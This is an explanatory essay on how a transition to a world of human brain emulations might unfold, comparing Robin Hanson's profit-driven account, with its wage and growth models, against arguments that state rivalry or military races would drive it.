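# From a human world to a world of brain emulations: the economic and military pressures that could drive the change

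## What a brain emulation is and why the route to an emulation world matters

A brain emulation, or "em", is a software copy of a particular human brain, close enough to the original to think and act as that person would. Earlier writers called it an upload. Nobody has built one. Neuroscientists treat it as a long-term engineering goal, while economists and philosophers ask what would follow if somebody achieved it. Emulations interest economists because an employer could duplicate a worker who exists as software. Cheap emulations could take over most paid work, and much of the world's power could pass to them or to whoever controls them. The transition is the period from the first working emulation to the time when emulations do most paid work. Writers disagree about what would drive it, and a transition driven by profit would probably produce a different society from one driven by rivalry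 between states or by war.

### Copying a mind without understanding it

The standard definition comes from a technical roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which proposed scanning a particular brain in fine detail and building from the scan a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulation from simulation. Suppose a brain in state x(t) receives sensory input I, moves to its next state by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and produces output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, for the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the brain only if it also follows the same rule f, allowing for a relabelling of the states.

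No brain model could pass a strict version of this test, because brains very probably contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny initial differences grow until two systems behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker test, in which the model's errors should stay smaller than the noise a living brain normally tolerates. An emulation would still diverge from the original brain, but no more than that noise might have changed the original's own course.

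A chatbot trained on someone's diary would not be a brain emulation, because the diary contains too little information to determine what the writer's brain is like. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) give this example in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. The chatbot can imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. A true emulation would recall the event or find that the memory was missing.

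Engineers who design or train an AI look for any mechanism that does the task well, whereas brain emulation copies one that already works. The economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared emulation to porting an old program to a new machine, and AI research to writing a new program from scratch. Programmers can port code without knowing why it works, provided they know the language it is written in. For a brain, the equivalent of that language is the behaviour of its cells.

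An emulation would therefore have a human character from the start. Hanson told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that ems would inherit the desires evolution gave to humans, including those that no longer serve any purpose. He also assumes that nobody will understand brains well enough to reorganise them, so only a limited set of tweaks will be possible. His whole approach depends on ems being recognisably human, because he can then use ordinary economics and sociology to study them.

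Whether an em would have experiences and whether it would be the same person as the original are separate questions. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, thinks that a good enough emulation would be conscious, but he is so unsure about personal identity that he would hesitate before any scan that destroyed the brain. The economic arguments don't depend on either answer, but they do require what Sandberg and Bostrom call a "social role-fit emulation", one that can do all the tasks of some normally human job.

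### Three ingredients

Hanson told Horgan that emulation requires cheap computers, sufficiently detailed brain scans, and models of how every kind of brain cell processes signals.

The computer has to keep track of about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, the junctions between them. Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory and the connections between chips now limit simulations on the scale of a mammal's brain more than processing power does. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, builds on their figures to estimate that one emulation at human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class chips, which AI companies use in bulk. It would need that many mainly because the synapse data would fill three to five petabytes.

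The scan has to show which cells connect to which, and enough of the chemistry to tell what each connection does. Most of the experts at the 2007 workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap thought this would take a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. The plausible methods at that scale destroy the brain, because they involve chemically fixing the tissue, cutting it into very thin slices and imaging them. So far researchers have complete maps only for small animals such as the fruit fly, though the Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) says human emulation may be possible within our lifetime.

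A scan records a brain at a single moment. To run an emulation from it, programmers need rules for how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones and how the cells change with experience. According to the LessWrong post, neuroscientists understand signalling over milliseconds fairly well. Learning involves changes over hours, days and weeks, and nobody can yet watch those changes synapse by synapse in an intact brain. An emulation without the rules for learning might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, and it would greatly interest scientists. But it could not form new memories, so employers would have little interest in it.

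Brain emulation assumes that at some level between atoms and whole brain regions, the finer detail stops mattering for behaviour, much as a physicist can predict the output of a laser without following each atom. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation, and nobody has tested it on a human brain. Most of the workshop's participants guessed that the right level lies somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the chemistry inside parts of cells. If there is no such level, better scanners will not help. Sandberg and Bostrom also concede that researchers need some understanding of the brain to know which data to collect and how to test the result.

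### Copying, speed and saving

Every scenario for the transition depends on an operator being able to copy a mind once it is software, run it faster or slower, and save it to restore later.

A new copy has the same memories, skills and habits as its original, and the two then diverge as their experiences differ. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson guessed that the first machine might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy only millions, and the millionth copy perhaps thousands or less. Only the template, the mind from which many copies are made, has to be scanned and trained, so that expense occurs once. Human workers take about two decades to raise and educate, whereas a copy is ready at once. In 1994, Hanson already thought that copying would have more dramatic consequences than speed or long life, because the number of workers could grow as fast as factories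 made hardware for them.

An emulation's speed-up is how many times faster it runs than a biological brain. In his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects the cost of running an emulation to rise in proportion to its speed over a very wide range, and takes a thousandfold speed-up as typical. At that speed, an emulation does 1,000 days of thinking, or about 2.7 years, in one calendar day, and about 82 years in a calendar month.

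A thousand copies running at human speed would do the same 1,000 days of work in one calendar day and, on Hanson's assumption about cost, for the same money. But they would work in parallel, while the single fast mind can take steps in order, each building on the last. That is more useful for a long design problem or a war plan than for call-centre work.

The thousandfold figure describes mature hardware. The LessWrong post puts early emulations at no more than about five times human speed, because all the chips must finish each update of the neurons before the next one starts. The software must update every neuron once per 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, so at N times human speed the chips have 100/N microseconds per update. On a fleet of 20,000 chips, the arithmetic alone takes about 11 microseconds. That fits within the 20 microseconds available at five times human speed, but not the 10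 available at ten times. At a thousand times human speed, the chips would have a tenth of a microsecond, less than a signal needs to cross the network and return.

Hanson is describing specialised hardware perhaps a century away, so the two estimates can both be right. But the transition starts with the early machines. With a fivefold speed-up, a developer who is one month ahead gains five months of thought instead of 82 years. Hanson also gave an economic reason to expect modest speeds at first. The earliest ems would work with humans and with equipment built for human reflexes, so extra speed might not repay the cost of the hardware. Arguments about the transition that depend on a very fast first mover therefore look weaker than those that depend on copying, although the first copies would also be scarce because each would need tens of thousands of chips.

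Ems can also be saved and restored. Hanson expects that ems could afford to archive a copy every five minutes of their own time, so a crash would erase a few minutes of an em's memory rather than end its life. Scott Alexander, reviewing the book in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), imagines an em surgeon who performs five operations a day and needs to remember nothing from one day to the next. The hospital gives the surgeon one good night's sleep, saves the result, and starts that rested copy each morning. When the copy begins to tire, the hospital lets it finish the current operation, deletes it, and loads the rested copy again, so the surgeon never needs a second night's sleep.

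The same ease of storage makes theft a serious danger. Hanson warned in 1994 that if pirates stole a single copy of an em, millions of duplicates might end up working in secret as slaves.

### The society of *The Age of Em*

Hanson's book describes in detail what a world with these powers might look like. In the scenario its *Introduction* summarizes, billions of ems, perhaps trillions, live in a few tall, hot, crowded cities, where cooling pipes take up about as much room as computers. Most of them descend from about a thousand humans, the people best suited to em work, and all the copies of one person form a clan that looks after its members and is legally responsible for them. At any moment most ems are "spurs", copies made for a task of a few hours, who then end or retire to a much slower speed. Competition keeps wages near subsistence, which for an em means just enough to rent the hardware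 it runs on. Ems work for half or more of their waking hours, but their virtual surroundings are beautiful and they don't suffer hunger or disease. The economy doubles about every month. Humans earn no wages and live comfortably on their investments, far from the em cities. The era may last only a year or two of calendar time, though it feels like millennia to a typical em.

Hanson describes a society that has already settled down. MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview from a research centre on the digital economy, places it "modestly far into a post-em-transition world". Hanson also assumes competitive markets with little regulation, partly because such a world is easier to analyse. He calls the result a baseline from which others can project variations, and he lists some himself, including laws against copying, stronger global government and faster progress in AI.

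Hanson's predictions depend on assumptions about how the transition goes. Low wages require many competing suppliers of labour, and Hanson puts the threshold at about a thousand scanned humans competing for jobs. If one company or ministry held the only good templates, it could choose how many copies to make and what to pay them. The prediction that humans retire comfortably assumes that their property rights survive the upheaval. The prediction of unrestricted copying assumes that no authority is strong enough to stop it, and Hanson grants that tight global coordination could do so, though it would require intensive surveillance. The transition would have to produce all of these conditions quickly. Hanson thinks the economy could go from today's growth rate to doubling every few weeks or months within roughly five years.

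Alexander admires the book but objects to the way it reasons from competition to efficient institutions. He compares it with a forecast from 1900 that English would drop the letters C, X and Q because they were inefficient. The comparison is a little unfair, since a language doesn't risk bankruptcy by keeping spare letters, as a firm does by paying double for labour. But it does apply to the parts of the picture that depend on law and politics, where wasteful arrangements can last for centuries. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Hanson expects his analysis to be useful for at least 30 percent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and for at least 10 percent if they may not.

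### Rival accounts of the route

The main accounts of how an emulation world would come about differ considerably. Hanson expects firms and investors in search of profit to build emulations and spread them, with nobody in overall charge. Others expect a government that fears its rivals to pay for a crash programme and use its lead to secure itself, perhaps permanently. Carl Shulman argues that selection would favour what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members accept deletion for the sake of the group's shared aims. Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg emphasise the order in which computers, scans and cell models become good enough, because that order affects how sudden the change would be. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that AI will be able to do the work first and far more cheaply, which would leave little economic reason to build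 emulations.

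## The case for a transition driven by profit

Hanson expects profit to drive the transition because almost every business buys labour. A firm that could supply skilled labour for less than current wages would find customers in every industry. In a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, he put wages at about two-thirds of all income in rich countries, and counted much of the other third as an indirect cost of labour. Manufacturing then made up less than 10 percent of US output, so even a dramatic advance there would leave most of the economy largely unchanged.

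### From long-shot projects to the first sales

*Emulations Go Foom* (2008), Hanson's contribution to a debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, sets out the commercial sequence step by step, starting with the decision to invest. Exclusive rights to make ems for less than most human wages would be worth many trillions of dollars, so even a project with a 1 percent chance of success might be worth funding. If the prize were $10 trillion, that chance would be worth $100 billion, enough to justify an attempt costing $1 billion but not one costing $1 trillion. Hanson thinks a trillion-dollar attempt could still make sense for society, but he doubts that anyone able to raise the money would believe in the project, because so many clever people make wild claims. Once an attempt costs less than $1 billion, he expects dozens of groups to try.

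Most of these groups would fail within a decade, because few investors tolerate losses any longer. Others would learn from their failures what to avoid, and the chance of at least one success would grow with the number of attempts. If 50 groups each had an independent 1 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 40 percent.

Eventually one group builds an emulation that is clearly sane and cooperative. Running it may cost far more than any human earns, so the group has nothing to sell yet. But everyone now knows that it can be done, and investors put much more money into the field. The leading group now works mainly on making its emulation cheaper to run. Its engineers try shortcuts in the software, checking each time that the emulation stays sane. Hanson expects savings of several orders of magnitude, mostly from many small improvements, with the easy ones coming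 first.

Yudkowsky doubted those savings. Nobody in this scenario understands how the emulated brain works, but he argued that engineers who could make it a thousand times cheaper without driving it insane would also know enough to upgrade it. He added that some of the tests might amount to torture or killing. Hanson answered that he had willing volunteers in mind, and that the first emulation would probably reproduce far more detail than it needed, so engineers could save a great deal by removing the excess.

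That is plausible, but the commercial case depends on how much of the detail engineers can leave out, and nobody knows how much that is. Suppose the first em costs a thousand times a lawyer's salary and engineers can cut the cost only tenfold. The group then has to wait for computers to become a hundred times cheaper. If prices halve every two years, that takes about 13 years, which is longer than Hanson thinks investors will wait.

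Ems would start to sell once an em costs substantially less than hiring humans in some profession to do the same amount of work, provided members of that profession are available to scan. An em that runs at twice human speed and costs $150,000 a year does two years of human work each year, so its employer pays $75,000 per year of work. In his 1994 essay, Hanson expected ems to start in jobs that need only crude contact with the physical world, such as writing novels or doing mathematics. He thought janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers.

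Even then, Hanson allows months or years for regulators to approve the product, sellers to learn how to market it, and employers to reorganise their workplaces. Different groups might be the first to build an em, the first to sell one, and the first to make ems very cheap.

### Why the leader would stay only about a year ahead

Hanson finds it hard to see how the leading project could be much more than a year ahead of its rivals when it gets its first emulation working. He gives no calculation to support this judgement. He cannot imagine many different ways to build an emulation, so rivals would probably already be using a similar approach and would not have to retool. News of a success, even an absurdly expensive one, would also bring them enormous sums of money.

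The estimate rests on Hanson's view of how innovations spread. He thinks life gained a vast lead over non-life, and humans over other animals, mainly because little information about the winners' innovations could reach the losers. Farmers and industrialists had neighbours who could copy them, so their leads were far smaller. Em projects would resemble the farmers because they would risk leaking information to outside suppliers, distributors and regulators, and would risk leaking more once they began selling ems. Hanson expects them to sell anyway because the revenue would be so tempting.

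Hanson also doubts that a team can use its own product to get far ahead of its competitors. The computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart saw early that computer tools could help people build better ones, and he foresaw the broad features of later tools. But he could not turn that insight into success for his own team. According to Hanson, the winners in computing owed more to standards, marketing and regulation than to a better understanding of the key ideas.

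When challenged, Hanson granted that companies keep some secrets. He claimed only that human projects leak far more to each other than early humans leaked to chimpanzees. Carl Shulman replied that copies of a few loyal engineers could do the leader's research without leaking it.

The value of a year's lead depends on when it comes. As long as ems cost more than human workers, the lead brings prestige but no revenue. If the leader's own economy were already doubling every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in that year. Hanson's estimate therefore supports a balanced outcome only if rivals catch up before growth takes off, or if the leader has to share its growth with the firms it buys from and sells to. Both happen in his scenario, where the race to cut costs comes before mass sales, and the sales then speed up the whole world economy. The winner's shareholders could then make many trillions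 of dollars, and the leading country might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution. Hanson does not see how anyone could gain more than that without a strong world government or a powerful cartel.

### Copying until pay meets rent

Hanson's 1994 argument about wages starts with an em who works as a contract lawyer and has no preference about whether more people like her exist. If somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, she will probably agree if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. If lawyers' pay is high enough, she may agree even when the copy has to borrow money to buy its own hardware and repay the loan from its wages.

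Suppose 1,000 human contract lawyers each earn $100,000 a year, and an equally good em runs at human speed on hardware that rents for $20,000 a year. The first copy has $80,000 a year left after rent, and some of that can go to whoever financed it. More copies follow, but clients hire the extra lawyers only if pay falls. If demand for lawyers has an elasticity of 2, meaning that a 1 percent fall in pay leads clients to hire about 2 percent more of them, clients will employ 4,000 lawyers at $50,000 each, or 25,000 at $20,000. Copying stops when pay reaches $20,000, because one more copy could not cover its rent. Clients then spend $500 million a year on lawyers, up from $100 million.

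The elasticity of demand affects the number of copies but not their eventual pay. With an elasticity of 0.5, clients would employ only about 2,200 lawyers at $20,000, and total spending would fall by more than half. Pay would still fall to $20,000, because as long as it is higher than that, someone can profit by making another copy.

Hanson's argument holds even if most ems refuse to take part. It requires only a few who will accept low pay, as long as there are enough of them that they can't agree to keep wages up. Those few can be copied until they fill a whole profession, so a large share of all contract lawyers could be copies of one person. The same happens in professions where no em has trained, because a copy can borrow money to train if the wage is high enough to repay the loan.

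This result depends heavily on competition. Hanson noted that a family of copies might centralise its decisions about copying, to control prices and recover the cost of training its template. Suppose one owner held the only template good enough for contract law. With the same demand, that owner would earn most by stopping at 6,250 copies and charging $40,000 for each, twice the rent. Leaks are so important to Hanson's account because they create the rival suppliers who push pay the rest of the way down.

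The example also fixes the rent at $20,000, but a boom in ems would raise it because every profession would be bidding for the same machines. If there is hardware for only 4,000 em lawyers, then, ignoring any humans who stay in the trade, pay cannot fall below $50,000, and competing operators will bid the rent up to match. The ems still earn only a subsistence wage, since all their pay goes to rent. But the hardware's owners collect an extra $30,000 per machine, and a human lawyer can still earn $50,000.

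| Situation | Pay per lawyer | Lawyers at work | Who gains from pay above $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | $100,000 | 1,000 | The lawyers |
| Competing owners, ample hardware | $20,000 | 25,000 | Nobody |
| One owner of the only template | $40,000 | 6,250 | The template's owner, $125 million a year |
| Competing owners, hardware for 4,000 | $50,000 | 4,000 | The hardware's owners, $120 million a year |

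High rents would pay for new chip factories, whose output would bring rents back down towards the cost of making the machines. A shortage therefore delays the fall in wages only until enough hardware is built, which could take a long time at first. If an early em needs 10,000 to 40,000 chips, as the LessWrong post on emulation and AI estimates, the rent per chip would have to fall to $2 a year or less to bring the em's hardware cost down to $20,000 a year. In the first years of a commercial transition, computer owners might gain the most, while human wages fell slowly.

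### From cheap workers to fast growth

Machines have replaced human workers for two centuries without pushing growth close to the rates Hanson describes. In IEEE Spectrum, he explains this by comparing human tasks to a landscape and machine abilities to a rising sea. When machines take over one task, such as assembling cars, the remaining human tasks, such as designing cars, become more valuable, so wages can rise overall. But ems have roughly human abilities at everything, so the landscape is a wide plateau for them, and a small further fall in their cost would let them take over most tasks at once.

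Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, puts this into a standard growth model. Output is

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

where A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including factories and education. Each exponent gives the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1 percent. Labour is the sum of human workers and machine workers, L = H + U, so the two are perfect substitutes. While machine workers cost too much, U is zero and labour grows only as fast as the human population. Once they are cheap enough, investors can manufacture labour, and its price falls along with the price of computers.

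Let a be the yearly growth of general technology, h the growth of the human population, and p the rate at which computer prices fall. Steady growth is then

g = (a + α·h + γ·p) / (1 − β − γ)

before machine workers arrive. Afterwards the same formula holds with labour's exponent moved over to computers, so that α becomes 0 and γ becomes α + γ.

Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. Technology grows by 1 percent a year and population by 1.5 percent, and computer prices halve every two years, so p is about 35 percent. Without machine workers, growth is 2.07 percent divided by 0.48, or 4.3 percent a year, which doubles the economy in 16 years. With them, it is 10.4 percent divided by 0.23, or 45 percent a year, which doubles the economy in about 18 months. The numerator is five times as large because workers now get cheaper as fast as computers do. The denominator is about half as large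 because the economy can reinvest its output in more workers.

The result is quite sensitive to the inputs. With exponents 20 percent larger, the economy doubles in less than six months. If people insist on human service in some jobs, so that human labour keeps an exponent of 0.05, it doubles in 27 months. If computer prices halve only every four years, doubling takes almost three years. Hanson also tries a version in which technology improves with experience. In that version, lowering the human exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 the model has no steady growth rate at all. A model this sensitive to the third decimal place of an input can show that very fast growth is possible, but it is little use for estimating how fast.

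Hanson calls his main version conservative because it doesn't let faster growth speed up research. In other respects it favors fast growth, since it assumes that new capital is ready as soon as somebody pays for it and never wears out. These simplifications matter little when the economy doubles every 16 years, but much more when it doubles in six months, because a chip factory might take longer than that to build. Such growth also needs huge investment. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson argued that rates of return now depend on how impatient people are to consume, whereas in a fast-growth economy the limit on investment would be the world's total wealth.

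Even if ems improved gradually, they could replace human workers quickly. In a more detailed version of the model, jobs differ in how far humans outperform computers. Suppose the human advantage is three times as large in a job at the 75th percentile as in one at the 25th. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22 percent a year, computers go from doing a quarter of job types to doing three-quarters in four years.

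### Does history point to doubling in weeks?

The conservative model gives doubling times of months or years. The estimate of weeks is extrapolated from past growth. Hanson estimates in IEEE Spectrum that for about two million years, the human population doubled every quarter of a million years. After farming began, it doubled about every 900 years, roughly 250 times as fast. Since the Industrial Revolution, world output has come to double about every 15 years, 60 times as fast again. If the next transition brings a similar jump, Hanson says, the economy will double in between a week and a month. But dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives a range of about three weeks to three months.

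The shorter figures come from Hanson (1998). *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. Hanson's preferred version has three growth modes (hunting, farming and industry) and lets each new mode either replace the previous one or build on it. It gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next mode. A simpler version adds up four modes, including one between farming and industry with a doubling time of 58 years. It fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent against 1.7, but its possible values for the next doubling time range from under three weeks to four years.

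The preferred version, which points most firmly to a doubling time of weeks, has the worse forecasting record. When Hanson tested both versions on data up to 1900, the four-mode version projected that output would grow 35-fold over the next century, and the preferred version projected 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. The preferred version has also done poorly since. Its underlying doubling time for industry is 6.3 years, and it puts the midpoint of the change from farming to industry at 2020, which implies that output should have doubled in about 13 years early this century. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, finds that output doubled between 2000 and 2019.

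Roodman reads the same history as one long acceleration, in which a larger economy grows faster because more people produce more ideas that everyone can use. On the right scale, the farming and industrial revolutions look like gentle waves around a straight line. If that is correct, they were not clean jumps whose size we could expect to see again. Roodman also points out that Hanson's fit has the odd implication that the dynamics behind every later revolution were already at work among our ape-like ancestors, but were too small to notice.

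Roodman's curve also has a problem, because it reaches infinite output when extended forward, with a median date of 2047. Roodman takes this as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it looks, not as a literal forecast. Three researchers fitted a similar curve to population in 1960 and projected an infinite number of people by 13 November 2026. Even on Roodman's reading, though, the steady growth of the last two centuries does not rule out a sharp acceleration.

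A more recent result is evidence against both. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that US productivity has grown by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages, so its growth rate tends to fall. This weakens any forecast that extends exponential curves. It affects Hanson's economic model much less, because most of the growth in that model comes from cheap workers. With growth in general technology set to zero, the model's economy doubles in about 20 months instead of 18. Growth would slow far more if the price of computing fell more slowly.

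Hanson has usually been more cautious than the headline figures. In the abstract of a later version of his growth paper, he writes only that the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he complained that the opening of the IEEE Spectrum article was bolder than his last draft, which had said that a great discontinuity "may" come. In a later statement, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he describes a transition lasting roughly a decade, after which the economy doubles every few months or faster. A doubling time of months is easier to defend than one of weeks, because the economic model can produce it without relying on evidence from prehistory.

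### Why Hanson expects bans to fail

Many voters would want to stop the transition, and Hanson expects people to strongly resist competing for wages with "machine-people" who have strange values. But he thinks a ban would only delay the transition. Unless a world government or a strong treaty prevented it, some country would allow ems and profit from them. Inside the countries that banned ems, the wealth they could produce would create what he calls a "sprawling, unruly black market".

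An effective ban would raise the reward for breaking it. In the lawyer example, it would keep pay at $100,000, so anyone running a hidden copy on $20,000 of hardware could clear $80,000 a year. The copy might also run on a server abroad. Hanson concludes that under modest enforcement there would still be huge numbers of cheap ems, and only their legal status would change. They might be illegal workers, slaves of their owners, free tenants who face eviction if they can't pay, or free debtors whose lenders can repossess their hardware.

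He also thinks delay would make the transition worse. Computers would keep getting cheaper during the ban, so the first ems would be cheap and fast. The change would then be more sudden, and the first few people scanned would have a bigger advantage over everyone after them.

History also seems to support Hanson on this point. A small minority took up farming, and their communities grew so fast that they soon made up most of the world's population. A country that refused ems would risk being outgrown in the same way. Suppose a country with a hundredth of its rival's output allows ems and the rival doesn't. Its economy would overtake the rival's in about seven months if it doubled every month, or in about 11 years if it doubled every 18 months, as in Hanson's conservative model. The rival could hardly pass a law in seven months, but in 11 years it could impose sanctions, negotiate a treaty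 or change its mind, so the case against bans is much weaker at the slower rate.

The comparison with farming has other limits. Nobody coordinated a worldwide attempt to stop farming, so we can't tell from its spread whether such an attempt would have worked. Early ems would also be easier to police than early farmers. Each em would need tens of thousands of chips and a scanner that few laboratories could build, and inspectors could look for both. The black-market argument becomes strong only once an em fits on hardware that a small firm can hide.

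The comparison is more worrying for workers. In his growth paper, Hanson found that farming mostly replaced hunting because the two competed for the same land and labour, whereas industry built on farming, each supplying the other with workers or better tools. When he sketched a graph of how the next transition might look, he assumed it would be as smooth as the industrial one. Yet he told MIT IDE that ems would be very close substitutes for people, which makes their arrival more like that of farming than that of industry. A hunter could learn to farm, and a country or company can adopt ems, but a human lawyer can't become cheap to copy unless an investor picks that particular lawyer to scan.

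### A society of owners and lineages

A transition driven by profit would produce a society based on property and contract. Nobody would have designed it, and many firms would own the hardware, the templates and the loans. Hanson's description of that society depends on many more inferences than his argument about wages does. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), accepted Hanson's premise about the technology but complained that the reasoning in *The Age of Em* was not rigorous. Still, some features of that society follow fairly directly from how lenders and owners would behave.

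Lenders would decide which people were copied in large numbers. They would look for capable people who value life even when it is hard, because such ems are the most likely to repay. They could refuse credit to any em whose fellow copy had deliberately defaulted, or lend to a whole family of copies at once. Either practice would give each family a reason to police its own members. The number of families is less certain. Hanson later allowed for up to a thousand, but in 1994 he thought that if scanning stayed expensive, copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every job. Competition between a few dozen families would be much easier to suppress than competition between a thousand.

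Hanson argues that almost every human could gain by living on investments, because total wealth rises even as wages fall. If an investment kept pace with an economy growing at 45 percent a year, $10,000 would become about $900,000 in ten years. Someone who started with nothing would not share in this growth and would lose the wages that most people live on today. Hanson therefore advised readers in 1994 to spread their savings across shares and property, and in 2016 he told MIT IDE that everyone should have assets or insurance to cover their needs. He admits that many people won't do this and will later ask politicians to fix the problem.

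Even if human owners keep their property, which other writers doubt, their share of the world's wealth would probably shrink. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of *The Age of Em*, predicts that human investors would do well at first and then lose ground as resources flow to companies that ems control.

To address inequality among humans, Hanson proposes taxing ems and their copies and giving the money to those who would otherwise lose. He prefers this to banning ems because total wealth would still grow faster than it would without them. He concedes in a footnote that if each copy counts as a person, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

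## The case for a state project that takes a decisive lead

In Hanson's account, investors abandon most emulation projects after about ten years without profits, but a government that fears a rival can keep paying for much longer. Two other participants in the 2008 debate expected states to take over the transition. The economist James Miller argued that they would start early. Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term effects of new technology, described how one state might get so far ahead that nobody could resist it.

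### A first em that nobody could sell

Miller's *Billion Dollar Bots* (2008) starts from a trade-off between hardware and software. A team with crude software can still run an em if it has enough computers, and cloud computing lets it rent a huge number of them for a short time. Miller imagines a group that spends $300 million on a thousand hours of off-peak computing, which at his rough prices would buy the use of about $3 billion worth of hardware. The em might think at a tenth of human speed, so it would get about 100 hours of thought, enough to show that it worked. Miller expects rich people and firms to pay for this even at a large loss, because the first to succeed would be sure of a place in history.

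Nobody could make money from such an em. If speed rises in proportion to hardware, running it at human speed would take $30 billion worth of computers, which at Miller's prices would rent for about $26 billion a year. If computer prices halve every two years, the rent would take about 36 years to fall to $100,000, the salary of the contract lawyer in Hanson's example. Even if engineers made the software a thousand times more efficient, the rent would take about 16 years to fall that far.

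Everyone would know during those years that cheap ems were coming. Miller suspects that governments would respond by spending trillions of dollars on crash programmes like the Manhattan Project, and thinks they would worry too little about whether the results were safe. Hanson answers that governments have left "a vast graveyard of wasteful government projects" meant to win some technological race. They choose the wrong races, he says, and overestimate both the value of being first and the harm of coming second. His argument is a good reason to expect governments to waste much of the money. But it also partly supports Miller's forecast, because a government that overestimates the value of being first will spend more.

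A long wait makes it more likely that states will pay for the work, because private investors will lose patience. But it also gives every government with enough money years to start its own programme, which makes it harder for any one state to get far ahead. Miller's scenario therefore better explains why there might be a race than why anyone would win it decisively.

### The dilemma between two militaries

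Miller thinks the American and Chinese militaries might end up in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would prefer that everyone slow down and make sure the ems were friendly, meaning safe for humans. But each would do better by taking big risks to win, whatever the other did. Miller gives no payoffs, but his description implies the following ranking, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the American result first.

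| | China is careful | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma only if each side prefers a risky victory to careful development by both, which depends on how dangerous a rushed project is. Suppose a safe victory is worth 100 to the US, careful development by both is worth 80, defeat is worth 20 and a disaster is worth nothing. A rushed project causes a disaster with probability d. If China is careful, the US gets 80 by being careful too, and an average of 100 × (1 − d) by racing. Racing is the better choice only if d is below 20 percent.

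If China races, the US faces the danger of a disaster whether or not it races too. If d is the probability of disaster and the US has an even chance of winning, racing is worth 60 × (1 − d) to the US and being careful is worth 20 × (1 − d). Racing is therefore better unless disaster is certain.

So if d is above 20 percent, each state will want to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call this a trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap*, and argue that a race to build superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks, would be one. In their example, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival has more than a one-in-nine chance of doing the same. Even imperfect inspections could give it that much confidence.

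Katzke and Futerman's conclusion may not carry over to ems. They think racing is dangerous because rivals might attack, because the developers might lose control of the AI, and because whoever controlled it would have too much power at home. Rivals and ambitious officials would be just as dangerous in a race for ems, but losing control seems less likely when the project starts with copies of people the government knows and can question. If a government concludes that d is only 5 percent, it will face Miller's dilemma again, unless it values a shared outcome almost as much as victory. A government that only wants to survive might value them that way, but one that wants to dominate would not.

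Miller hoped the US would be so far ahead that China would not try to win and the US could go slowly. He doubted it, given how fast China was growing. Hanson objected that there need not be a race. In a follow-up post, *Total Tech Wars* (2008), he argued that most conflicts in our society take place under peace and property rights, where the winners rarely do others much harm. On that view, defeat in the example above is worth far more than 20. If it is worth 75, the most the US can gain by racing when China also races falls from 40 to 12.5, and a programme costing trillions might not be worth the money. Miller's case therefore depends on each government believing that the loser would be at the winner's mercy.

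### Why a government might seize a successful firm

A private firm might still build the first cheap em, but Shulman doubts that it could keep the technology. He wrote that he "very much" doubted any American or Chinese president who understood the issues would fail to nationalise the firm.

Shulman thinks governments would be less likely to leave ems in private hands than to let citizens own nuclear missiles. He argues that ems would soon outnumber humans, push wages below what a human needs to live on, and upset the military balance between countries. A democracy would also have to deny them the vote or hand them political power. His post *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008) adds that governments could take the technology under national security laws. Even if the government didn't intervene, a chief executive might hesitate to release ems, because profits would be worth little if the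 economy were about to collapse.

Hanson replied that nuclear weapons are good only for war, whereas firms and countries would adopt ems for the same reason they adopt any technology that cuts costs. But ems could do both civilian and military work, and a government could treat the two differently. It might buy ems for its army, forbid exports and tax the firm that sells ems as lawyers. Shulman's reasons show that a government would want a lot of control, but not that it would need to own the firm.

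Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that leading AI companies are trying to automate AI research while investing a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. So private firms can raise money on the scale of a national project, and governments have so far let them. The comparison with emulations is imperfect because officials may not yet expect the upheaval that Shulman describes. But it makes nationalisation look less automatic than he suggested, since a government would have to recognise the danger before the technology spread.

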